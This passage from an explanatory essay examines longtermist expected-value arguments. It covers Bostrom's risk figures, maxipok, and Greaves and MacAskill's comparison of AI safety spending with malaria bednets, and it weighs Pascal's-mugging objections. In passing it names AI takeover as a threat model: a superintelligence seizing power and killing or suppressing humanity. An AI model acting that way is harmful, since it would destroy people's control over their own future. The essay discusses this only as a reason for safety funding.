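If the reduction is 10^-20, a future of 10^52 lives outweighs a billion present lives unless its probability is below 10^-23. That is about the chance of winning a one-in-50-million lottery three times in a row. Since 10^30 is 10^21 times a billion, correcting a tenfold overestimate of any input would still leave it 10^20 times a billion. Someone who is merely sceptical about digital minds or space travel therefore can't avoid the conclusion by using more modest numbers. They would have to rule out the large futures almost completely, as in the first two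 rows, where a reduction of 10^-20 is worth less than a thousandth of a life.

The conclusion is much more sensitive to the assumption that the value of lives adds up without limit. Bostrom explicitly assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. But each further life might add less than the one before, with a limit on the total. If that limit were what 10^16 lives would be worth under simple addition, a 10^-20 reduction in risk could never be worth more than 10^-4 of a life, however many minds the stars could power.

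*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example that makes such a limit attractive. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy, free and at peace. It is hard to believe that any other future could be good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But a limit on value also has odd consequences. How much good an action does would depend on how much value already exists elsewhere, so the happiness of ancient societies or distant aliens would affect what people ought to do today. And if a great deal of value exists elsewhere, anything humanity adds is a small change, and a curve that levels off is almost straight over small changes. Someone who accepts the limit might then act much like someone who simply adds up lives.

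Bostrom used the figure of 10^-20 as an illustration and did not claim that any particular project would reduce the risk by that amount. His remarks about error suggest that nobody could show that one did. He argues that when scientists calculate an extremely small probability of disaster, the chance that their analysis contains a serious flaw may be much greater than that probability. Likewise, anyone who calculated that a project lowers existential risk by 10^-20 would have far more than a 10^-20 chance of being wrong, perhaps even about whether it lowers the risk at all.

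Comparing a tiny cut in existential risk with a billion lives is simple only if saving the lives has no effect on the risk. Bostrom thought it almost certainly would have one, and that the value of that change, positive or negative, would almost certainly exceed the value of the lives saved. On the Earth-only figure, this is true if saving them shifts the risk by more than 10^-7. That seems likely, but the direction is hard to predict, because a billion more people might include the scientists who prevent a pandemic or the ones who cause it.

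### Safety against speed

Bostrom's 2003 argument that safety matters more than speed is more secure, because it does not depend on the number of future lives. He compared two ways of losing part of the same future. Suppose a settled universe would produce value v each year for T years. A delay of d years then loses v × d, and reducing the risk of losing everything by r gains r × v × T. The two are equal when d = r × T, whatever the value of v.

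If T is a billion years, this formula gives Bostrom's figure, in which reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. The reduction he used in 2013, one millionth of a percentage point, would be worth a delay of 10 years.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord generalizes this picture by drawing the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so that the total value of the future is the area under the curve. Other things equal, a future that lasts a thousand times as long is a thousand times better, and making it slightly more likely does a thousand times as much good. The gain from reaching each stage a year earlier does not grow with duration in this way.

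Large populations make delay sound far more urgent than it is. At Bostrom's rate of 10^38 lives lost per century of delay, a one-year delay loses 10^36 lives. But a billion years at that rate would contain 10^45 lives, so the delay loses a billionth of the total. If future people are biological, the loss is 10^15 times smaller but still a billionth of the total. Even if humanity lasted only a million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

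Bostrom overstated slightly when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. A year's delay loses a billionth of the future's value, so only a risk reduction of at least a billionth would make up for it. He might reply that any policy able to delay technology by a year would change the risk by much more than that, which is plausible if the total risk this century is anywhere near the 10–20% he calls typical of estimates. The formula does not show whether a delay would make people safer, and it might make them less safe if they only lived longer with weapons they could not control.

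Delay may lose less value than the formula implies. The formula assumes that the end date is fixed, for example by stars that burn out whether or not anyone uses their light. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) argues that the value of faster progress depends crucially on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If it does, people go through the same history sooner and gain no extra years at the end. Bostrom himself suggested in 2013 that an advanced civilisation might do best to save its energy for as long as possible, because some computations need less energy in a colder universe. He called a delay of several million years "brief" in this context.

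The argument applies less clearly to AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, disputes the use of Bostrom's 2003 essay to argue for slowing AI down. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxies empty, but AI systems that killed everyone might settle them. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the related point that an AI takeover, even if it killed all humans, would not end the civilisation that humans began. How much of the future would be lost depends on whether the machines were conscious and what kind of lives they had. All of this is also specific to the total view, since for people alive today, ten years is a large part of what they stand to lose.

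### The maxipok rule

Bostrom named his rule maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome. To see why someone who cares about total value might adopt it, suppose that every future without an existential catastrophe is worth about the same amount, V, and that every future with one is worth roughly nothing. The expected value of an action is then V multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Since V is the same for every action, the best action is the one that makes this probability highest, however large V is.

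Bostrom distinguished the rule from maximin, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can eliminate the risk of extinction, so the worst case is always that everyone dies soon. Maximin therefore implies that people should enjoy themselves while they can, which he thought was implausible.

The assumption that all surviving futures are about equally good is doubtful. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which maxipok gives the wrong answer. Terrorists have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments could reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government. But the new government would be authoritarian and permanent, and would make every later year 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours forming it, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. If V is the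 value of a future in which humanity survives without this government, the expected value of the future is 0.99V without the government and 0.95V with it. If V is 10^16 lives, following maxipok loses the equivalent of 400 trillion lives in expectation.

Large numbers of future lives are therefore a reason to value any lasting improvement, whether or not it reduces existential risk. If a reform made every future year better by one part in a hundred million, it would be worth about 10^8 lives on the Earth-only figure, as much as Bostrom's reduction in risk. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had already objected that Bostrom's reasoning supports protecting humanity's long-term potential in general, not just reducing existential risk. The objection assumes that people can make small improvements that last for millions of years. *Beyond Existential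 Risk* suggests that AI could make this possible by enforcing a constitution indefinitely.

Bostrom anticipated part of this, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. He suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would, over time, approach the best course. *Beyond Existential Risk* counters that an immortal dictator might find out what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up the stars and use them for very different purposes, so the future could realise any share of the possible value.

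Some readers thought the paper was attacking a stronger rule than Bostrom had proposed. In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, one of them pointed out that a rule of thumb is never right every time, so one counterexample does not refute it. The commenter said it should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than they would with another rule. A second commenter thought maxipok would be easier for rivals to agree on, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it afterwards.

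### What Bostrom left open

Bostrom was more confident about the importance of existential risk than about the comparison with a billion lives, which he presented only as something one might argue. He wrote in the paper's summary that, on many theories of value, even "relatively small" reductions in risk have enormous expected value. He said that his simplifying assumptions about the value of lives could be relaxed, but he did not redo the calculations without them.

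One of the two problems his note leaves unresolved is that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however slim, has infinite expected value. If every action carries some such chance, all actions have the same infinite expected value, and the method cannot rank them. Bostrom had also set infinite populations aside in 2003, and Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures of finite length.

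The comparison with a billion lives depends on expected value still being the right guide when the chance is 10^-20, or one in a hundred billion billion. Bostrom wrote that the paper would not discuss the problems raised by extremely small chances, and he gave no separate argument for trusting expected value at such probabilities.

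## What did these numbers imply for spending on AI safety?

Bostrom put a value on tiny cuts in existential risk but did not say what they would cost, which a donor choosing between causes also needs to know. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill estimated how much a given sum would reduce the risks from asteroids, pandemics and AI, and compared the future lives this would add with the lives the same sum could save now. On their most cautious estimate of the size of the future, spending $100 on AI safety was as good as saving 100 lives, while spending it on preventing malaria would save a fortieth of a life.

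Greaves and MacAskill chose malaria because they needed a figure for the best that money can do within the next hundred years or so. GiveWell, which compares charities by the good they do per dollar, estimated in 2020 that handing out insecticide-treated bednets saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treated this as a rough upper limit, noting that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had searched hard for something that helped people more in the short term and had struggled to find it. A more speculative project might still do better. They left out work on factory farming to avoid comparing the suffering of different species.

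They also ignored any effect bednets have on the distant future. Their argument doesn't rule out that handing out bednets is also the best way to help future generations, but they think this unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same project were best for both present and future people.

### The calculation for AI

They worried that a superintelligent AI might seize power to pursue its own aims, then kill or permanently suppress humanity. Or an authoritarian government might build one first, use it to dominate the world and leave it in charge for ever. The money would pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and for policy work to help countries and companies cooperate.

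The calculation has four steps:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1%, or 10^-3.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.
3. The $1 billion therefore reduces existential risk by 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5, or 0.001 percentage points.
4. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by 10^-12, or one in a trillion.

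Multiplying 10^-12 by the expected number of future lives gives the value, in lives saved, of spending $100 on AI safety. This is a trillion lives if the expected number is 10^24, a million if it is 10^18 and 100 if it is 10^14. Even 100 lives is 4,000 times what $100 spent on bednets achieves.

Not all of these lives would be saved in the ordinary sense, because the catastrophe could leave many beings alive but badly off, for instance if a ruling AI or a dictator wanted a large population. If an outcome is as bad as extinction, Greaves and MacAskill count it as the loss of the whole future and express the value of avoiding it in lives.

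Their claim that AI safety matters even on a person-affecting view relies on this large population. It therefore does not fit well with the estimate of 10^14 lives, which assumes that computers will never be conscious. If unconscious machines killed everyone, no one would be left to fare badly, so on that estimate the claim applies only to futures in which many people live on under a bad regime.

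### Three sizes for the future

Greaves and MacAskill believed that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives was at least 10^24, which they used as their main estimate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the 10^27 lives in Newberry's Solar System scenario is enough to reach that figure, so it does not require confidence that people will settle the galaxy.

They sympathised with the worry that relying on this number alone would leave the case "driven purely by tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios", so they repeated every calculation with two lower figures. Their "low" estimate of 10^18 assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of the Solar System scenario and no chance of digital minds or of settlement beyond the Solar System. Their "restricted" estimate of 10^14 excludes space settlement and digital minds, leaving only Newberry's million years on Earth. In *Summary*, a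 short account of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Thornley also reaches 10^14, but by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives a century.

In the first version of the paper, from September 2019, Greaves and MacAskill used a single figure of 10^15 future lives rather than a range. They based it on a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years at ten billion people a century. One of their examples was a $10,000 donation towards better global institutions by an imaginary philanthropist called Shivani. They supposed a 1% chance of a world government within a century, and that $1 billion of grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasted as long as civilisation. Shivani's share of the benefit then comes to 100 lives. By 2021 AI had become their main example of improving the future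 without preventing extinction, and their main estimate of future lives was a billion times larger.

A version of the paper appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, Oxford University Press). The figures given here for AI, pandemics and asteroids come from the 2021 working paper.

### How many future lives each cause needs

Greaves and MacAskill made the same calculation for pandemics and asteroids. They estimated that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would reduce this century's extinction risk by about one in 2.2 million, a figure that depends on a disputed model of how often very deadly pandemics occur. For asteroids, they first considered NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began looking for large objects near the Earth in 1996 and had cost $71 million by 2012. They then considered spending a further $1.2 billion to find any remaining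 asteroids more than 10 kilometres across.

Spending $100 on a cause that reduces the risk matches spending it on bednets when the number of future lives equals 0.025 divided by the reduction in risk.

| Cause | Cost | Reduction in risk per $100 | Lives per $100 with 10^24 future lives | With 10^18 | With 10^14 | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1 billion | 10^-12 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
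| Spaceguard Survey (past) | $71 million | 5 × 10^-16 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Pandemic prevention | $250 billion | 2 × 10^-16 | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | about 10^14 |
| Further asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 3 × 10^-19 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | about 8 × 10^16 |

Further asteroid detection beats bednets only if the expected number of future lives is astronomical. The threshold is 8 × 10^16 lives, or 800 million years at ten billion lives a century, so people would have to expect to last for most of the Earth's habitable lifetime or to live elsewhere as well. For pandemic prevention, the threshold is about a million years. On the restricted estimate, pandemic prevention falls just short of bednets, but it would beat them if the same reduction in risk cost $180 billion instead of $250 billion, which Greaves and MacAskill call the extreme upper end of the likely cost.

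The argument for spending the first $1 billion on AI safety requires only 25 billion future lives, about three times the number of people alive today. Humanity would reach that number in two and a half centuries, so the argument does not depend on people settling other galaxies, creating digital minds or even surviving on Earth for very long. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, the argument would require only 2.5 billion lives, fewer than are at stake among people already born.

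On the restricted estimate, AI is also the only one of the four causes where new spending is more cost-effective than bednets. The Spaceguard Survey was twice as cost-effective as bednets, but NASA has already done that work, and the remaining undetected asteroids pose a much smaller risk. So Greaves and MacAskill's claim that their case holds even with 10^14 future lives depends entirely on the AI estimate.

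### The inputs on which AI loses

Greaves and MacAskill give one set of inputs on which AI safety saves fewer lives per dollar than bednets: an expected number of future lives of only 10^14, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and $1 billion averting 0.001% of such catastrophes. Each $1 billion then reduces the risk by 10^-10, so each $100 reduces it by 10^-17. Multiplied by 10^14 lives, this gives 0.001 lives per $100, 1/25 as many as bednets save.

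All three pessimistic inputs have to hold together, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Future lives | Chance of AI catastrophe | Share averted by $1 billion | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
| 10^14 | 0.001% | 1% | 1 |
| 10^14 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 10^14 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 10 |

They call it unreasonable to combine the inputs that make AI safety spending come out worse, though they offer little argument beyond the numbers. Two of the inputs do look extreme. Expecting only 10^14 future lives means assuming space settlement has almost no chance of happening, and a 0.001% chance of catastrophe is a thousandth of the lowest estimate they attribute to experts.

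The share of catastrophes that $1 billion would avert is harder to judge. Someone who accepts the 0.1% risk and expects 10^14 future lives will still prefer bednets if they think $1 billion spent on AI safety would avert less than one in 400,000 of the catastrophes. A person who thinks nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe could plausibly believe this.

The share also has to be net of any catastrophes that the spending causes. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill suggested that Shivani might fund safety work at OpenAI, which was itself trying to build highly capable AI. A grant there might make the technology safer, or might bring it sooner. They reply to such doubts that it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That argument supports a positive net effect, but not one as large as 1%.

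Other people may use a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single one. If their range includes the losing combination, they can say only that AI safety is better than bednets on some of those probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would include that combination, but they admit this is less clear than their claim that nobody should adopt it as a best guess.

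### Which inputs rest on evidence

GiveWell could draw on studies measuring the effects of bednets, but Greaves and MacAskill say "there is no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of what AI safety spending achieves.

Greaves and MacAskill summarise expert opinion on the chance of catastrophe as 1–10% and then use 0.1%, a tenth of the bottom of that range. Surveys give their figure some support. One published in 2018 asked 352 AI researchers about the existential risk from human-level AI, and the median answer was 5%. An earlier survey at a conference on global catastrophes had the same median, though people who attend such a conference are likely to worry more than most. These answers are informed guesses, since there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against.

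The 1% share averted is the authors' own estimate, and they cite no source for it. Their closest support is evidence that few people were working on the problem. The safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were small, and Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with a strong focus on the problem, spent less than $30 million a year on it. At that rate, $1 billion would have paid for more than 30 years of the foundation's grants. A neglected problem often has cheap solutions that nobody has tried yet, but it can also be neglected because nobody knows what to try.

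The funding and survey figures date from 2018 to 2021, except for the 2008 conference survey. A donor in a later year would need newer figures, particularly for how neglected the work is.

The asteroid estimate is better supported, but less so than its precision suggests. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of one in 150 million for the chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth this century. They then assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that efforts to deflect it or prepare for it would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Multiplying the three gives Thornley's reduction of one in 300 billion. Matheny's 2007 estimate, which they had cited in 2019, implies a reduction of 2.5 × 10^-15 per $100, more than 8,000 times larger than the later estimate. If two asteroid estimates can differ by that much, the AI estimate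 could easily be wrong by a factor of 4,000, which is the gap between AI and bednets on the restricted figure.

Greaves and MacAskill consider a more general doubt about whether anyone can know what will help. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because they could not have had the scientific revolution in mind. People funding AI safety may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that whether a decision is reasonable depends on what people know when they make it, and that their numbers already allow for unknown considerations. This explains why ignorance does not justify doing nothing, but it does not make the 1% more reliable.

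Their stronger reply is that if nobody knows which projects reduce the risk, a government could pay for research to find out, and the findings might make later spending much more effective. It could also save the money in a long-lasting fund until a good opportunity appears. The objection that nobody knows what works therefore succeeds only if a critic can show that no worthwhile project exists now and that nobody is likely to discover one. Saving is less attractive for AI than for other causes, because the catastrophe could happen before the money is spent.

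### How much to spend

A high return on the first $1 billion does not show how much to spend in total. Greaves and MacAskill claim only that the world now spends far too little. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects, since the cheapest ways of reducing risk would have been used up.

The number of future lives matters much more for deciding how much to spend in total than it did for the first $1 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the good done by an extra $100 of AI safety spending is inversely proportional to the total already spent, and equals Greaves and MacAskill's figure when that total is $1 billion. If bednets kept saving lives at the same price, they would become the better use of money after $4 trillion of AI safety spending on the estimate of 10^14 future lives. With 10^18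 lives, that point would come after spending the world's entire output, roughly $100 trillion a year, for 400 years, and with 10^24, for 400 million years.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley object that a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots", because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use it to guide their policy on catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill allow that there may be a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, but say that rich societies are nowhere near it. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal form of longtermism, which the standard arguments establish, from a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

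### Individual donors

Greaves and MacAskill think that roughly the same reasoning applies to individual donors. A gift of $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so if the benefits are proportional it reduces existential risk by 10^-10. On the restricted estimate this is worth 10,000 lives, compared with two and a half if the money is spent on bednets. They also argue that a graduate who could become either a development economist or an AI safety researcher would do more expected good in AI safety.

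Greaves and MacAskill think the first donations probably do more good per dollar than later ones, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. This counts against the objection that small donations achieve nothing until the total is large enough. Organisations working on these risks also accept donations of any size.

They later suppose that $10 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, and say that a $10,000 share would reduce it by one in ten billion. The correct figure is one in 100 billion. Theirs would be right for the $1 billion they used earlier, so the $10 billion is probably a slip.

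On either figure, Shivani's $10,000 donation will almost certainly not affect whether a catastrophe happens, while spending it on bednets would probably save two or three people. One objection is that it is fanatical to chase such small chances, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They take the objection more seriously for an individual donor than for a society spending $1 billion, which would have a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

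## Why did critics compare the argument to Pascal's mugging?

The journalist Dylan Matthews compared the argument to Pascal's mugging because he thought the same logic could defend almost anything. He made the comparison on the American news site Vox in 2015, after spending a weekend at Google talking about charity with people who thought a tiny chance of protecting the future was worth paying for.

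### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

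Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, saw that the probability of such a threat may not fall as fast as the number of victims rises. On one formal version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. But a short program can describe a gigantic number. Adding an arrow to the number in the threat makes the threat slightly less probable but vastly increases the number of victims, so the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying the better bet.

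Most people would dismiss the mugger's threat and walk away. Yudkowsky worried that an AI designed to always act on the expected-value calculation could not. Tiny differences between extremely unlikely threats would then determine everything it did. He had no solution, though he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. One reply to Pascal is that some other god might reward only atheists, and since both rewards are infinite, the bets cancel. The number of lives at stake in Yudkowsky's threat is finite, so the case for paying and the case for refusing cancel only if both are exactly as likely to save those people.

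*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the idea into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay its contents many times over. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that he will keep his promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly replies that a larger promise is harder to believe, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much.

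The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can grant any number of happy days. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10^16 days would make the deal fair. The mugger offers 10^18, which gives an expected return of 100 days for a wallet worth one. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

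Baumann (2009) replied in the same journal that the trick works because the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has settled on a probability. If Pascal's probability fell in proportion to the size of the promised reward, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. But it is hard to find a good reason for it to fall that fast. One proposal, covered in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, is that a claim to have power over very many people should start out less probable the more people it involves. Applied to a future of 10^52 lives, a strictly proportional penalty would completely cancel the number. But the proposal closely resembles the Doomsday Argument and is open to the same objections.

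### How close the resemblance is

The people Matthews met at Google agreed that donors had only a very small chance of reducing the risk from AI. According to excerpts in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), they argued that even an infinitesimal increase in the probability that 10^52 people will exist saves far more lives than fighting poverty. Matthews responded with the example of a wizard who asks for money to save humanity. Anyone who accepts their argument seems committed to paying the wizard too.

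Bostrom's 2013 calculation has the features that make the mugging disturbing. Its reward grows much faster than its credibility falls. When he moved from people on Earth to simulated minds among the stars, he multiplied the number of lives by 10^36 but reduced the probability only to 1%. The conclusion also holds despite enormous errors in the inputs, and the action almost certainly fails. Someone who had taken a 10^-20 chance every second since the Big Bang would still have less than a 1% probability of having succeeded.

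Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that a mugger could adapt the scheme to existential risk with few changes. In a pub, the mugger hands Pascal's descendant Bostrom's paper, which estimates 10^16 future lives on Earth. He then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the only vaccine comes from the brewery that supplies the pub. The brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, so he asks Pascal to buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and the story about the brewery a one in a million chance. The combined probability is 10^-15, so with 10^16 lives at stake, buying the pint would save an expected ten lives.

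Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. The mugger agrees that the pint is then worth only a tenth of a life. Taking a life to be 20,000 days, he calculates this as 200 days, although a tenth of 20,000 is 2,000. Either number is a good return on £2, and Pascal buys the drink.

The mugger then warns Pascal that concern for future lives will keep making demands on him for the rest of his life. Driving to one shop instead of another might mean colliding with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an equally silly story about the other shop. But the two risks cancel only if they are exactly equal. If they differ by 10^-15, the difference is worth ten lives in expectation, which outweighs any ordinary reason for choosing a shop. Expected value reasoning could therefore take over every small decision, even when nobody is asking for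 money.

In other ways the comparison is unfair. Yudkowsky's stranger can name any number, whereas physics limits the number of future lives. The highest bound Bostrom mentions is about 3 × 10^94 lives. Someone who gave the whole story a probability of 10^-100 could therefore dismiss Bostrom's argument, but the stranger could still name a number large enough to outweigh that probability. The stranger also offers no evidence but his word, while estimates of the number of future lives rest partly on astronomy. The weak point in the argument is the 10^-20 reduction in risk, which was only an illustration.

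### Three chances that the debate runs together

When critics call the probability tiny, they could mean the chance that a catastrophe happens, the chance that a given action averts it, or the chance that a vast future follows. The story Balfour's mugger tells requires both the plague and the brewery's role in stopping it to be real, and both are absurd. In Bostrom's digital example, the catastrophe is not improbable, since the median answer in the poll he cites is 19%, and he gives the vast future a 1% chance. Nearly all the improbability comes from the action, which has about a one in 20 billion billion chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

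Advocates of AI risk reduction usually defend the view that the chance of catastrophe is significant. AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* argues that people worried about AI think disaster is quite plausible, perhaps even probable, and that it would not be surprising if a technology smarter than its makers wiped them out. Critics who disagree should therefore explain why disaster is so unlikely, rather than invoke Pascal's mugging. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the worry about AI starts from a negligible danger. But Matthews mainly doubted that a donation would help, and a donation can do almost nothing to reduce a danger even when that danger is substantial.

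The table shows how many lives must be at stake for $1 billion of AI safety spending to match the 250,000 lives that bednets would save for the same money.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of catastrophes averted | Reduction in risk | Lives that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10^-3 | 250 million |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10^-5 | 25 billion |
| 10% | one in a billion | 10^-10 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
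| 10% | 10^-19 | 10^-20 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

If the danger is serious and the money does some good, as in the top row, the lives of people already born are more than enough to justify the spending. The second row, which uses Greaves and MacAskill's probabilities, requires counting a few centuries of future people. The astronomical numbers become necessary only when the money does almost nothing, as in the last two rows, and the argument then also depends on the chance of a vast future. If there were only a one in a million chance that people would settle space, the settled future would have to hold a million times more lives, or 2.5 × 10^31 in the bottom row. Some defenders accept that the argument may have to rely on such small chances, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney has concluded that the case for longtermism might depend on a tolerance for them.

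### The charge of invented precision

Matthews also objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that works on AI risk, might reduce the chance of disaster by 10^-17, which would save 10^35 expected lives, or by about 10^-66, which would save far less than one. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell which number was right, and the decision to give depends on it.

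Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He argued that a probability of 10^-66 is easy to rule out because nothing anyone seriously considers is that unlikely. To show how small it is, he described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when he is carried off by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. A newspaper then lands on his body, reporting a tied election and lottery numbers that make him a winner for the second week in a row. Multiplying rough probabilities for all these events gives 10^-65. Anyone who thinks a donation has a 10^-66 chance of working must consider its success ten times less likely than that story.

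Alexander is right about the chance that a donation helps. But a donation might also do harm, and the difference between the two probabilities can be as small as 10^-66, or negative, even if neither probability is tiny. His tornado example doesn't rule that out. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $1,000 reduces the risk by 10^-11, a million times more than the larger of Matthews's two numbers, but Greaves and MacAskill also have to assume that the good clearly exceeds the harm.

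Critics also object that this estimate and the one for bednets are both given in lives per dollar, which hides how much less evidence supports the first. Anyone could use the same formula to take money away from AI safety too, by proposing a danger to something even bigger than humanity's future. In this respect the method resembles a mugging, because the side with the biggest number gets the money whatever the evidence.

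Some versions of the complaint reject probabilities for the far future altogether. There are infinitely many possible futures, and proportions in an infinite collection depend on how it is arranged. A row of alternating black and white balls seems to be half black, but if there are infinitely many of each colour, they can be rearranged so that every white ball follows two black ones, and the row then seems to be two-thirds black. On this view, "the expected number of future people" has no meaning. The objection seems too broad, because infinitely many things could also happen while a die is in the air, and its chance of landing on a six is still one in six. To value a reduction in risk, people can group the possible futures into those where humanity dies out this century and those where it survives. They would still need an average number of future people for the second group, and there the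 objection is stronger than the die example suggests.

Defenders also answer that the critics have to be very confident. Someone who thinks there is less than a one-in-a-billion chance that 10^24 people will live should, by ordinary betting logic, accept £2 now in exchange for a promise to pay £1 billion if that happens. Few people would feel sure enough to take that bet. The argument is strong against those who dismiss space settlement out of hand, but weaker against Matthews, because it is normal to be almost certain that one's own $1,000 will not prevent the end of the world.

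A critic might accept the probabilities and still prefer bednets because their effects are better known. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than on an urn with an unknown mixture. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should worry about uncertainty in the world's prospects rather than in their own contribution. Nobody knows how much danger humanity is in, and paying for protection doesn't obviously add to that uncertainty.

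*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for the possibility that he has made a mistake about his expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would protect him from the next mugger. This advice makes sense for estimates as small as Bostrom's, but it doesn't imply that the answer should be zero, since there may still be some chance that the large number is right after allowing for error.

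### Objections to the ethics

Other critics would object whatever the probabilities were. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres describes a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 10 billion of the 10^23 people who might live in our supercluster in the future. The longtermist helps the 10 billion because there are more of them. The example doesn't involve a small probability, since the 10 billion would benefit for certain.

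Torres then imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other adds a millionth of a percentage point to the chance that 10^14 people will come to exist. By their arithmetic the buttons are equally good, so they would have to toss a coin, and Torres hopes that readers would not. Torres rejects the premise that creating a person is as good as saving one. On a person-affecting view, the second button is worth little even if the arithmetic is exact. Reducing the chance of extinction by that amount would also save about 80 people alive today in expectation, far fewer than a million.

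Torres's essay goes too far when it quotes Bostrom's ranking of existential risk above all other priorities without mentioning that it was a conclusion for utilitarians. Torres also warns that enormous future value could excuse atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill answer that moral limits on seriously harming people may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit. For example, France could have had liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. This answer is reasonable for people who accept such limits, but it relies on moral limits that the calculations leave out.

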